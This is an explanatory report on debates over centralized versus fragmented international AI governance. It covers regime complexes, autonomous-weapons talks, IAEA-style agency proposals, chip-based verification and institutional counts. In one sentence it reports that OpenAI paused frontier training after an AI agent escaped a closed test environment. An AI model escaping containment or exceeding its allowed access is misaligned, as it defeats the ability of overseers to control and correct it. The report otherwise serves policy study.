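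An informal body does not need to be ratified. The Canadian-French panel, renamed the Global Partnership on AI, began work in May 2020, less than two years after the two countries first announced it, even though the United States opposed it for much of that time. These cases suggest that binding commitments slow governments down more than centralization does. The informal central body that Erdélyi and Goldsmith wanted to start with might therefore avoid much of this objection, but it would have little power.

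Cihon and colleagues give a better reason to expect delay in AI. They cite research on international law and technology which found that agreement is hard when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when some parties know much more than others. Both are true of AI, where a few countries lead and companies know more than governments. But separate institutions would have to deal with the same countries and companies.

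A central institution may also be brittle, meaning that it breaks or stops working when circumstances change. As an example of resistance to change, Cihon and colleagues cite the ILO, which had great difficulty in the 1990s reforming how it makes rules. A central institution also gives lobbyists a single target. In their main text, Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the WHO during the 2009 flu pandemic, but in their summary table they say only that the WHO was accused of it. They add that having many parallel institutions has a weakness too, because only the powerful can send people to all of them.

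They also argue that a single body makes every issue depend on one institution, while a decentralized system fails as a whole only if all its parts fail at once. This is true but less reassuring than it sounds, because if one institution deals with autonomous weapons and another with privacy, the success of one does not make up for the failure of the other.

Some designs make an institution less brittle. Members can renegotiate its rules at fixed intervals, add new parts as the need arises, or write rules that expire unless renewed. Cihon and colleagues accept that brittleness "is not an inherent weakness" of central bodies, but they still count it as an argument against such bodies.

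### Wide membership or strict rules

An international agreement can usually attract more members by asking less of them. Here "breadth" means the number of members and "depth" means the strictness of their commitments, which differs from Nye's use of "depth". The paper's main example is the Paris Agreement of 2015. Its negotiators wanted the United States to take part but did not expect the Senate to ratify a demanding treaty. They let each country set its own pledge and imposed few legal obligations so that the president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later left anyway, and the weaker terms remained for the other members.

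Cihon and colleagues think this dilemma is most serious for a central body, because people want one so that strong rules apply to everyone. Separate agreements let a reluctant power accept some commitments and refuse others. They cite a claim that the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, a US-led group, helped climate policy by obtaining voluntary commitments from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. For military AI, they mention a proposal for three treaties instead of one, covering the testing of autonomous weapons, legal liability for them, and limits on their use.

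Trade is an exception that the paper does not discuss under this heading. The WTO has both wide membership and binding rules because governments could exchange concessions across industries. An AI body's ability to combine the two depends on whether it can offer reluctant states something comparable, such as access to advanced chips or models.

The paper's main AI example changed within months. When Cihon and colleagues presented their work in February 2020, the United States was still refusing to join the Canadian-French project, but it joined in May. Global Government Forum reports that officials had apparently decided that staying out would give China too much influence. The decision partly fits the dilemma, because the United States joined a body that could not bind it. But it also shows that governments can change their minds about joining, and that rivalry can sometimes lead a state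 to join.

### Choosing forums and coordinating policy

Intellectual property is the paper's main example of forum shopping. Developing countries wanted the UN Conference on Trade and Development to handle the subject. Developed countries moved it to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. Cihon and colleagues observe that the United States has made most of the successful moves of this kind. Weaker states and campaigners can also switch forums. When talks on landmines stalled in the UN forum for conventional weapons, supporters of a ban wrote the Ottawa Treaty outside it.

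They suggest that a well-designed central body could deter forum shopping, but the history of intellectual property does not quite support this. Developed countries ended up at the WTO, the most centralized institution available, because it could enforce what they wanted. A strong AI body might attract forum shoppers in the same way. It would deter them only if it already covered the whole subject and the most powerful states had no better alternative.

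Examples of policy coordination also support both sides. The WTO has kept trade rules fairly consistent. But separate institutions can adjust to one another without a higher authority, and several have reduced greenhouse gases within their own fields at the request of the UN climate convention's members. Institutions also sometimes merge, as the GATT and a number of other trade agreements did in the WTO, though only after decades in which governments chose whichever forum suited them or did nothing.

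Some advocates of polycentric governance go further and compare institutions to firms in a market, where competition is supposed to leave each doing what it does best. Cihon and colleagues doubt that the comparison holds for AI, because a few great powers have so much influence over which forums succeed, much as a dominant buyer can dictate terms to sellers. The issues are also so closely connected that a rule about computing power would affect weapons, medicine and surveillance together, so an institution that dealt with only one of these areas could cause problems in the others.

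This is probably the paper's strongest AI-specific argument for some centralization. It supports a common body for computing power and data more strongly than a single body covering every use of AI.

### Machines that outperform every worker

*Fragmentation and the Future*, a longer version of the paper, appeared in the journal *Global Policy* in December 2020. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) draw on the history of environmental, trade and security institutions and apply their trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They conclude, as in the conference paper, that the outcome depends on the design of a central body and that fragmentation will probably last for now.

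The conference paper defines HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a definition taken from a survey of AI researchers. The 2019 submission required only that machines match an average human on most cognitive tests and economically relevant tasks. Treaty rules based on that lower threshold would apply much sooner.

In the conference paper, Cihon and colleagues connect HLMI to several of their considerations. HLMI might change the risks so quickly that an older institution's mandate no longer covered them. Governments could lose time by moving the subject between forums. International law did not clearly cover HLMI, so some institution would have to notice the gap and fill it.

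HLMI makes both options riskier. Decentralized governance lets institutions try different approaches and learn from failures, but that is much less attractive if a single failure could be catastrophic, as Kemp and colleagues feared it could be with an HLMI that did not share society's values. If governments design a central body before they understand the technology, they are likely to give it the wrong mandate, and they might not have 91 months to negotiate a better one.

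A central body for HLMI alone would avoid some of these problems. Few countries and companies are likely to be able to build HLMI first, so a small group could agree on strict rules without waiting for everyone. But the members of that group would have the most to gain from avoiding the rules, and everybody outside it would bear the risks without a say.

### A fate worse than fragmentation

Cihon and colleagues warn that governments could lock in "a fate worse than fragmentation" if they created the wrong central body. They expect an institution to be hard to change once its members are used to its procedures. If it proved ineffective but survived, it could block better efforts, because governments would be reluctant to create a competitor. A public failure might discredit later proposals for governing AI, including good ones. Building the institution would also divert political attention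 from organizations that already had some experience.

The argument holds only if governments cannot repair a bad institution. The ILO's difficulties suggest they cannot, but the GATT's growth into the WTO and the Kigali amendment suggest that states can correct an established regime, though slowly. The argument is therefore a better reason to make a central body easy to change than to avoid having one. Cihon and colleagues themselves thought a well-designed, modular organization "may be a desirable solution".

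For the time being, they recommended watching whether the existing institutions could organize themselves. Their three measures were "conflict", meaning contradictions among the institutions' rules and aims; "coordination", meaning joint projects and rules that reinforce one another; and "catalyst", meaning whether the institutions act on problems that nobody yet covers.

Researchers could survey officials and experts, map the links between organizations, and use language-processing software to look for contradictions among their documents. The OECD's AI Policy Observatory or the UN board of agency heads could review the results regularly. Governments could then decide whether to centralize further.

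However, the proposal does not specify how much conflict, or how many unfilled gaps, would justify a central body, so two governments could read the same results and reach opposite conclusions. The suggested reviewers, the OECD and the UN, also have an interest in the answer, because both work on AI and either might gain or lose a role if governments decided to centralize.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, Maas argues in his later book that many approaches to AI governance will prove too static unless they allow for changes in the technology, international law and the regime complex itself.

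### Autonomous weapons since 2020

Cihon and colleagues illustrated several of their points with the negotiations on autonomous weapons, which are systems that select and attack targets without human intervention. States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues described the talks as slow and already counted them among the "growing governance failures". Frustrated activists were threatening to move to another forum, as the landmine campaigners had done.

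The talks stayed in the same forum. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate 'killer robots'* (2021) reports that members at a review conference in December 2021 declined to start negotiating a treaty and agreed only to keep talking. Other forums then also took up the subject. Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024) describes a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 that called for informal talks in New York in 2025. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single state can block a resolution. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, the Security Council and a separate series of summits have also dealt with military AI since 2023.

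In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work under the convention. Its 128 member states agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) calls the final report "significantly watered down" but notes that a record number of states wanted to negotiate binding rules.

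On 21 November, after talks that ran past four in the morning, the members agreed to begin developing an international instrument over the next two years. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries would not accept the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate". Around 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding (Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

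These talks support the dilemma of breadth and depth. Including every major military power meant giving each a veto, and the members weakened the text until nobody used it. But the talks are weak evidence that centralization causes delay, because no central AI body was involved. States had a specialized forum for one use of AI, with other forums available, and still needed more than ten years to agree to start writing rules. Resistance from the states that have the technology explains the delay better than institutional structure does, a possibility Cihon and colleagues had allowed for in AI generally.

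The case also exposes a weakness in their plan for monitoring. There has been little conflict between binding rules on autonomous weapons because no forum has produced any. A survey that looked only for contradictions would find few, and readers might mistake that for a good sign. The catalyst question is more useful because it would show that the institutions noticed the gap early and have not filled it. Meanwhile, Human Rights Watch cites growing reports that such weapons are already in use.

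Forum shopping remains possible. Chronicle.lu reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention that would not require consensus. States that favor binding rules could then write a treaty without American or Russian consent. Landmine campaigners took this route in the 1990s, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined the resulting treaty.

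## Since 2023, who has wanted a central AI agency and who a network of institutions?

The founders of OpenAI, the UN Secretary-General and some researchers have called for a central agency, mostly for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers at policy institutes and universities have more often preferred a network of institutions, and governments have so far built something closer to that. The two groups disagree partly because supporters of a network are usually thinking of AI as a whole, from facial recognition to autonomous weapons, rather than just frontier models.

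### An agency for superintelligence

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known proposal in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean future systems far more capable than even human-level general AI. They thought that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest companies.

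The founders expected the world to need "something like an IAEA" for such systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear facilities and promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy. Under the founders' plan, any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, test whether they met safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed them, and require audits. Tracking the use of computing power and energy would help it find these projects. The founders expected to begin without a treaty. Companies could first adopt some of the likely requirements voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

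The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Projects below the threshold would need no licenses or audits. The founders thought the AI of 2023 posed risks similar to those of other Internet technologies, and that society could handle them in much the same way. They wanted the authority for future systems to which this comparison would no longer apply.

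The founders also wanted the leading developers to coordinate, either by joining a project set up by major governments or by agreeing to limit how fast AI's capabilities grew each year. They did not discuss scattered institutions, but they probably wanted a single organization behind such a limit because any leading developer left out could overtake the rest.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea of an IAEA for AI. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. But some researchers were still working out how an agency might function.

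### Chips in exchange for inspection

The 2023 proposal did not explain why states would submit to inspection. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could make access to advanced AI chips depend on it. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, describes four institutions that could all use this incentive:

- National regulators would require companies to report and assess any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. A training run is the process by which a model learns from data.
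- An International AI Agency would set common safety standards, monitor compliance, and help to share the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), would stop states from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation.
- The United States and its allies would train frontier models in a joint project with companies, at facilities with strong security.

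Regulators would use computing power as a rough guide to risk because they often learn what a model can do only after a company has trained it. Belfield takes 10<sup>26</sup> calculations as the emerging threshold. To look for secret training runs, an auditor could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data center. A chip that did not respond in time might be working on an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

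Belfield thinks national regulation needs an international agency above it because each government will want proof that the others are not undercutting its standards. Companies would also benefit, since they would not have to give a dozen regulators slightly different versions of the same information. The agency would grow in stages. Government institutes would test new models and share the results, and AI summits would turn the results into common safeguards. Monitoring would come next, and finally inspections of data centers.

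Critics of the comparison with the IAEA have said that states do not agree on the danger, that software is harder to control than uranium, and that the IAEA itself has failed. Belfield replies that the main powers already see frontier AI as a possible threat to national security, and that testing will show how serious it is. A trained model is software, but training one takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. The supply chain for that equipment is also very concentrated. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Belfield also says that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful.

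The reply about software is the most persuasive of the three, but it assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that better models will continue to require much more computing power. If developers found far more efficient methods, or could spread training across many small sites, inspectors would have less to find and the threat to withhold chips would matter less.

### The calls of 2026

Pressure for international control grew again in the autumn of 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspection agency, wrote that the world had governed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. The day before, AFP had reported a similar call from a candidate to succeed Guterres as UN secretary-general (*Candidate for UN chief calls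 for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026).

On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked governments to create, within a year, a framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common minimum standards for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and accountability for the companies that build it (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He wanted governments to build on two existing UN bodies, a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that Guterres is stepping down after a decade in office, so someone else will have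 to see the framework through.

A week later, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The two men argued that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. OpenAI had paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an AI agent escaped from a closed test environment, and they wrote that the pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage.

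| Proposal | What it would cover | What it would require | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, 2023 | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing power | Inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment | A new international authority |
| Belfield, 2024 | Training runs above a threshold of computing power | Common safeguards, in exchange for access to chips | An agency that grows out of safety institutes and summits |
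| Guterres, November 2026 | Frontier AI and the companies that build it | Common minimum standards and ways to verify risks | Independent oversight, in a form not yet specified |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Companies that develop frontier AI | Proof of safeguards before each increase in capability | Not specified |

The later OpenAI proposal revives the 2023 idea of a shared limit, but Constantin notes that it does not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Those were the main jobs of the agency in the earlier proposal. Guterres asked for oversight, but the Xinhua reports do not describe a new agency. Aguirre (2026) had complained about this kind of vagueness in September, in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*. Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced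 AI, welcomed the leaders' calls for coordination but thought the urgency required practical solutions.

### The case for many institutions

Supporters of a network start from the variety of the subject. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick list four functions that AI governance should serve:

- building a shared scientific understanding of what AI can do
- setting norms and standards, and bringing national rules closer together
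- sharing the benefits, especially with poorer countries
- protecting collective security, including against any existential risk from future systems

They argue that all of these must progress at once, and that institutions with different skills should divide the work. For example, a scientific panel needs experts who are free to disagree with governments, while a security agreement needs the governments that have the weapons. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, add that many of AI's problems have little to do with each other. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have little need to meet the engineers who write standards for business software.

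Klein and Patrick's other two reasons, which resemble Nye's, are that governments can choose different members for different tasks and can make progress without a treaty. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, Brookings, 2025) describes how this has worked. In 2016 Japan suggested that the G7 study AI. The G7 gave the work to the OECD, where it led to the principles that the G20 endorsed in 2019. In 2023 the G7 wrote a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced models. Another 49 governments joined a group to support it, and the OECD created a system for companies to report what they were doing.

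Kerry and colleagues take the Internet as their model. Data can reach its destination by many routes, so the network survives when one fails. They expect a network of institutions to be similarly resilient, with some efforts failing and others doing surprisingly well. They cite ICANN as proof that self-organizing governance can last. Kerry took part in ICANN's separation from the US government, first as an official and later as a lawyer. The group admits that AI raises much broader questions than technical compatibility, and that the Internet spread harmful information and needed security added later.

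Klein and Patrick concede that a regime complex has two drawbacks, incoherence and forum shopping. Incoherence also makes it harder to hold governments to account. They recommend agreeing early on shared principles and including rivals where possible, and they approve of Britain's decision to invite China to its 2023 AI safety summit.

Roberts and colleagues are more critical of the existing institutions, which they call a "weak" regime complex whose members have some links but mostly work separately. All the G20 governments support fairness in AI, but the European Union was moving to ban some uses of facial recognition on that principle while China allowed systems that recognize ethnicity. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the recommended tools into practice.

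Roberts and colleagues suggest strengthening the complex through common targets, better information sharing, partnerships between institutions and ways to resolve conflicts. An expert body would supply evidence that everyone could use. Ideally it would belong to the UN, but they doubt that governments would agree soon, so they propose the OECD as a stopgap, perhaps working for the more representative G20. They give new institutions lower priority because each one might fragment the field further.

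Roberts and colleagues base their optimism on climate policy. After the Copenhagen conference failed in 2009, governments relied less on one central agreement and encouraged action by cities, companies and individual states. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that states compete harder over AI than over climate, and that governments and companies often break their climate pledges. The example shows that a loose system can keep working after central talks fail, but not that it works fast enough.

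### Is there anything for inspectors to control?

Roberts and colleagues reject an IAEA for AI partly because AI "does not face the same physical bottlenecks" as nuclear technology. Belfield disagrees and thinks the bottlenecks in AI are tighter. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy sides with Roberts and colleagues. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he calls such an agency unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control.

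Each side is right about a different stage, the agency's supporters about training and the network's about use. A few companies make the equipment for training the largest models, so an inspector would know where to look. Once a developer has released a model for others to copy, there is no comparable place to stop it. An agency could therefore supervise training much more easily than use, but most of the harms that Roberts and colleagues discuss, such as bias and unfair surveillance, come from use.

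The evidence on chips supports Belfield less than the number of suppliers suggests. Kerry and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that appeared competitive with leading American ones on some tests, despite US controls on the most powerful chips. This shows that a country can get close to the frontier without free access to the best hardware, though one model does not prove that the controls had no effect.

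### What the UN's advisers proposed

In 2023, Guterres created a High-Level Advisory Body on AI with 39 expert members. Its interim report that December left open whether governments should create separate institutions or a connected network. But the Carnegie Endowment observes that the report assumed there would be more than one institution.

The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), measured how unevenly countries took part in international AI initiatives. Its main finding, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), was that only the seven members of the G7 belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, was the body's principal researcher when it drafted the report.

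The advisers' plan was for a better-connected regime complex with the UN near its center. They proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a body to coordinate standards and a fund to help poorer countries, among other things. They did not recommend an agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, but they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated.

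Governments accepted only part of it. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, provided for the panel and the dialogue. These produce evidence and discussion but cannot require anything of a state or a company. Kerry and colleagues report that governments declined to have the UN Secretariat manage the fund and avoided the proposal on standards. Chesterman writes that there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything architecturally ambitious.

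### Washington and Beijing

The United States has opposed a central authority under both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Biden's White House science director said that different forums were approaching different aspects of AI, which the Carnegie paper cites as support for a regime complex. In September 2025, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. At home, Trump brought AI executives together a year later to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports.

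China prefers the UN, and its General Assembly resolution on AI gave the organization a "central and coordinating role" in helping countries develop the technology. Kerry and colleagues explain that China wants this work to stay inside the UN system, where member states decide, while the United States relies more on companies and other groups. The two governments had supported each other's resolutions, but they agreed on aims, not on who should be in charge. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. China's support for a central UN role in helping countries develop AI is weak evidence that it would accept an agency with the much greater power to inspect Chinese data centers.

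Other governments have taken mixed positions. A French national commission called for a World AI Organization with binding standards (Belfield). But the website for France's 2025 summit included the conclusion that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" (Kerry and colleagues). At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control. They also wanted shared regional pools of AI chips, since many of their countries have little computing power of their own (Xinhua).

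### Maas's framework

Maas, who wrote the 2020 papers on centralization with two co-authors, thinks that asking which single institution would be best is the wrong approach. His book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025) examines how AI changes society, how it changes law, and how the institutions that deal with it interact.

For the last of these, he uses the theory of regime complexes. Rayón-Viña (2026), in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*, summarizes his method in five steps:

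- examine where new regimes on AI come from and whether they are politically viable
- map the institutions that already exist
- track whether they are becoming more fragmented or more integrated
- assess what this does to their effectiveness and legitimacy
- look for ways to make the whole system more effective, resilient and coherent

The method treats a regime complex as something that changes. UN talks on cyber security, for example, were split between two rival groups in 2019 but had moved to a single forum by 2026. Maas's third step is to look for such changes and ask what caused them.

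According to Rayón-Viña, Maas favors a plurality of institutions because it is more flexible and can adapt to rapid changes in AI. He is wary of blueprints, however. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas responds to people who doubt that international governance is possible. He replies that it does not have to be one comprehensive worldwide treaty, and that the political limits on governing a technology have often shifted suddenly. The second point also helps supporters of a central agency, because an institution that looks impossible now might become possible later.

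### Who is "we"?

Chesterman's main objection is that institutional design cannot be separated from the distribution of power. Showing that the world needs an institution does not explain why those with the power to create it would want to. He counted more than 400 uses of "we" in Maas's book, many of them about what "we" should do.

Companies hold much of that power. Chesterman argues that a few firms decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. States write international law mainly for one another. In the Global Digital Compact, for example, governments committed to making their own laws on digital technology comply with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights.

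He does not think states have become powerless. American controls on chip exports limited other countries' access to computing power. But the next administration declined to enforce the Biden administration's wider rule on chips and models. An international agency that depended on such controls would be vulnerable to the same policy changes.

The objection is fair, though it applies to more than Maas. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever also wrote about what "we" need, though they ran one of the companies concerned. Maas does leave room for power, since the first step is to ask whether a regime is politically viable. Rayón-Viña, who is more positive about the book, also finds too little in it about who gains and who loses from each reform. Chesterman wants red lines against uncontrollable AI and rules that make every AI system traceable to a responsible person, company or state, but he does not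 say which institution could enforce them, so the difficulty he identifies remains.

### Does fragmentation serve the powerful?

Long before the debate on AI, the legal scholars Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs made a related argument about states. They argued in 2007 that powerful states benefit from fragmented international law and help create it. These states negotiate many narrow agreements instead of a few broad ones, avoid giving independent authority to courts and secretariats, and change forums when the existing one stops suiting them. Weaker states then find it hard to form lasting coalitions or to trade support on one issue for concessions on another. Drezner's 2009 objection was that rich states can also afford the lawyers and delegations that many forums require.

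AI seems to fit this pattern. The G7 has started many of the rules, and about a hundred states had no part in the main initiatives. Kerry and colleagues think it logical for the G7 to lead, because its members develop much of the technology and have legal authority over many of the companies. A critic would object to G7 leadership for the same reasons. Roberts and colleagues, who favor a regime complex, admit that civil society groups with little money may not be able to attend every forum.

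Those who favor a network of institutions reply that no single company or government can capture all of them, and that weaker states can try new approaches in one forum when they are blocked in another. Developing countries did this successfully with medicines and patents. Roberts and colleagues also think an IAEA for AI would be easier to capture than the original, because large technology companies have strong commercial reasons to influence it.

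A central agency would not necessarily be fairer. Belfield's plan would build on American export controls and refuse advanced chips to states without certified regulation. The countries that control the supply of chips would have great influence over the agency, whatever its voting rules. The power critique is a good reason to reject the claim that fragmentation is neutral, but it does not show that centralization would help weaker states unless they also had votes that counted and an independent secretariat.

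### From "there will be" to "there should be"

Supporters of a network often predict one and then recommend it. In their Carnegie Endowment paper, Klein and Patrick first predict that the world "will likely see" a regime complex for AI, and later call a decentralized approach "well-suited to AI". The prediction could be right even if the recommendation were wrong. Keohane and Victor, for example, explained why climate governance had become a regime complex but doubted that it would cut emissions fast enough.

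Klein and Patrick's reasons for the second claim vary in strength. A division of labor does not require separate institutions, since one organization can have several departments. Their point about treaties, that binding conventions will be impossible on many AI issues for some time, is mostly about feasibility. Choosing different members for different tasks is a better reason, because this would be hard for a single organization with a fixed membership.

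Roberts and colleagues argue for the step more carefully. They judge each option in the abstract and under current political conditions, asking whether it would help states coordinate and whether its procedures would be democratic. They conclude that strengthening the regime complex is more desirable and more realistic than creating a central agency. But the agency they consider would have authority over AI in general, and they reject it partly because no body could have the powers to deal with so many problems. OpenAI's founders had proposed a much narrower agency that would inspect only the largest models. Roberts and colleagues discuss some specialized bodies, such as a joint laboratory for safety research, but they don't consider an agency of this kind.

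Kerry and colleagues describe decentralized efforts as "beneficial and the best fit" for AI, and predict that networks will remain the only form of cooperation able to keep up with it. They show that networks can produce principles and codes quickly, but offer less evidence on whether companies obey them.

The arguments for a regime complex therefore make a good case against a single institution for all of AI, but not against a narrow agency within the complex. Klein and Patrick's own list includes protection against existential risk, and an agency for frontier AI could provide it while other institutions dealt with standards, development and weapons. Nye allowed a similar exception for cyberspace when he suggested a special treaty for domain names and technical standards.

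Supporters of an agency sometimes make the opposite mistake of treating the need for an institution as a reason to expect one. The founders' 2023 proposal describes the danger of superintelligence and the powers an agency should have, but does not explain why the United States or China would grant those powers.

### The remaining disagreements

If an agency and a network can coexist, the disagreement is narrower, and partly about whether the great powers would join an agency. Belfield's incentive, the threat to withhold chips, works best on countries that depend on foreign chips and worst on China, which is building its own industry and already resents American export controls. Roberts and colleagues recall that at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, a Chinese delegate said these controls undermined the prospects for cooperation. The United States controls much of the chip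 supply, so the threat gives it no reason to accept inspection. It would need another motive, such as fear of what China might build in secret.

People also disagree about whether catastrophic risk requires one authority. Kerry and colleagues value a system in which some efforts fail and others take over, which is sensible when failures are small enough to learn from. OpenAI's founders were thinking of a technology for which even one failure might be too many. If a single developer outside the rules could endanger everyone, several good but partial agreements might not be enough. But one authority would not be enough either if that developer's government refused to join. Few states and companies can build frontier AI, so an agreement among them might reduce the risk more than a universal agency with weak powers.

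People also disagree about whether small bodies can grow into strong ones. Belfield points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that 178 of the UN's 193 members now belong to the agency. But Roberts and colleagues point out that the IAEA, founded in 1957, gained substantial powers only after the NPT of 1968, and that it was helped by a consensus on the danger of nuclear weapons, while there is no similar consensus about AI.

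The record on AI since then is mixed. Belfield expected the agency to grow out of government safety institutes and AI summits. Chesterman recounts that within two years of the first summit, Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes, and the 2025 summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its title. Many attendees thought that summit was more like a trade show. But the UN's scientific panel held its first meeting in July 2026, less than two years after governments agreed to create it, and Guterres now wants to use it as part of a stronger system.

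Chesterman doubts that steady growth will be enough. He argues that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War and the IAEA followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He acknowledges that governments acted quickly to protect the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol. But he thinks AI is moving faster than climate change, and that there is less agreement about the problem and less willingness to act together.

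## What do the international AI institutions look like when they are counted?

*The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg, finds more than a hundred international institutions that deal with AI. None is in charge of the others, their division of labor is weak, and they are concentrated in Europe. Guey, Bougault and colleagues call this study the first systematic analysis of the AI regime complex in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026). They compare fifteen institutions more closely to see where a new organization led by China would fit among them.

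Earlier writers mostly called AI governance a regime complex without measuring it. The counts support that description, but they also show that institutions doing similar work are not dividing it up, which gives supporters of a network some reason for concern.

### Counting policies, institutions and members

The size of the field depends on what one counts. *Governance Gaps* (2025), by the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, describes a database that by 2024 held 734 AI policy initiatives from 78 countries and regional organizations. The institute wanted to know whether such initiatives were gaining traction in the Global South. The total includes national policies, so it is a poor measure of how crowded the international level is.

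Lewin Schmitt's *Mapping global AI governance* (2021) sorted initiatives rather than adding them up, according to who was behind each one and whether it worked inside or outside the existing system of international institutions. International organizations were very active and tended to handle AI within their existing frameworks. Schmitt saw a regime emerging with the OECD at its center. The survey is dated, since it came out two years before the first AI safety summit, but it helps to explain why the institutions overlap. An organization founded for culture, trade or telecommunications keeps its old members and mandate when it takes up AI.

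The UN's advisory body on AI counted the members of the seven main initiatives and found that about a hundred states belonged to none of them. A field can therefore have many institutions while most states are missing from the most influential ones.

| Count | What it covers | Number | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igarapé Institute | Policy initiatives, including national ones | 734 | Spread over 78 countries and regional organizations |
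| Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg | International institutions | More than 100 | No hierarchy, concentrated in Europe, weak division of labor |
| UN advisory body | States' membership of major initiatives | 7 | Only the G7 members belong to all |
| Guey and colleagues | Prominent institutions and agreements | 15 | Western bodies stress rights and safety; others stress development |

### Scale, diversity, density and hierarchy

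In 2023 Tallberg and colleagues set out a research agenda that prioritized measuring the scale, diversity and density of the AI regime complex. Two of the co-authors, Geith and Lundgren, later carried out part of that agenda with their count. Tallberg and colleagues also saw an advantage in starting early, because researchers can watch the AI regime complex almost from its beginning, whereas Raustiala and Victor had to reconstruct the one for plant genes from decades of history.

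The three dimensions come from Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter, who wanted to compare regime complexes with each other and with looser systems that include private bodies. Scale is the number of institutions. Diversity is how much they differ in kind, as a treaty, an informal club of governments and a private standards body do. Density is how much they overlap and how closely they are connected, which researchers can measure by comparing their members and tasks.

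Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter treat hierarchy separately, as something that, like a division of tasks, can bring order to a large and crowded field. A hundred overlapping institutions would cause little trouble if they all deferred to one authority, or if each did a different job. Geith's conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, instead makes hierarchy a fourth dimension beside the other three. It uses a new dataset to follow the growth of international AI institutions from 2015 to 2024, and finds that no central regulator emerged.

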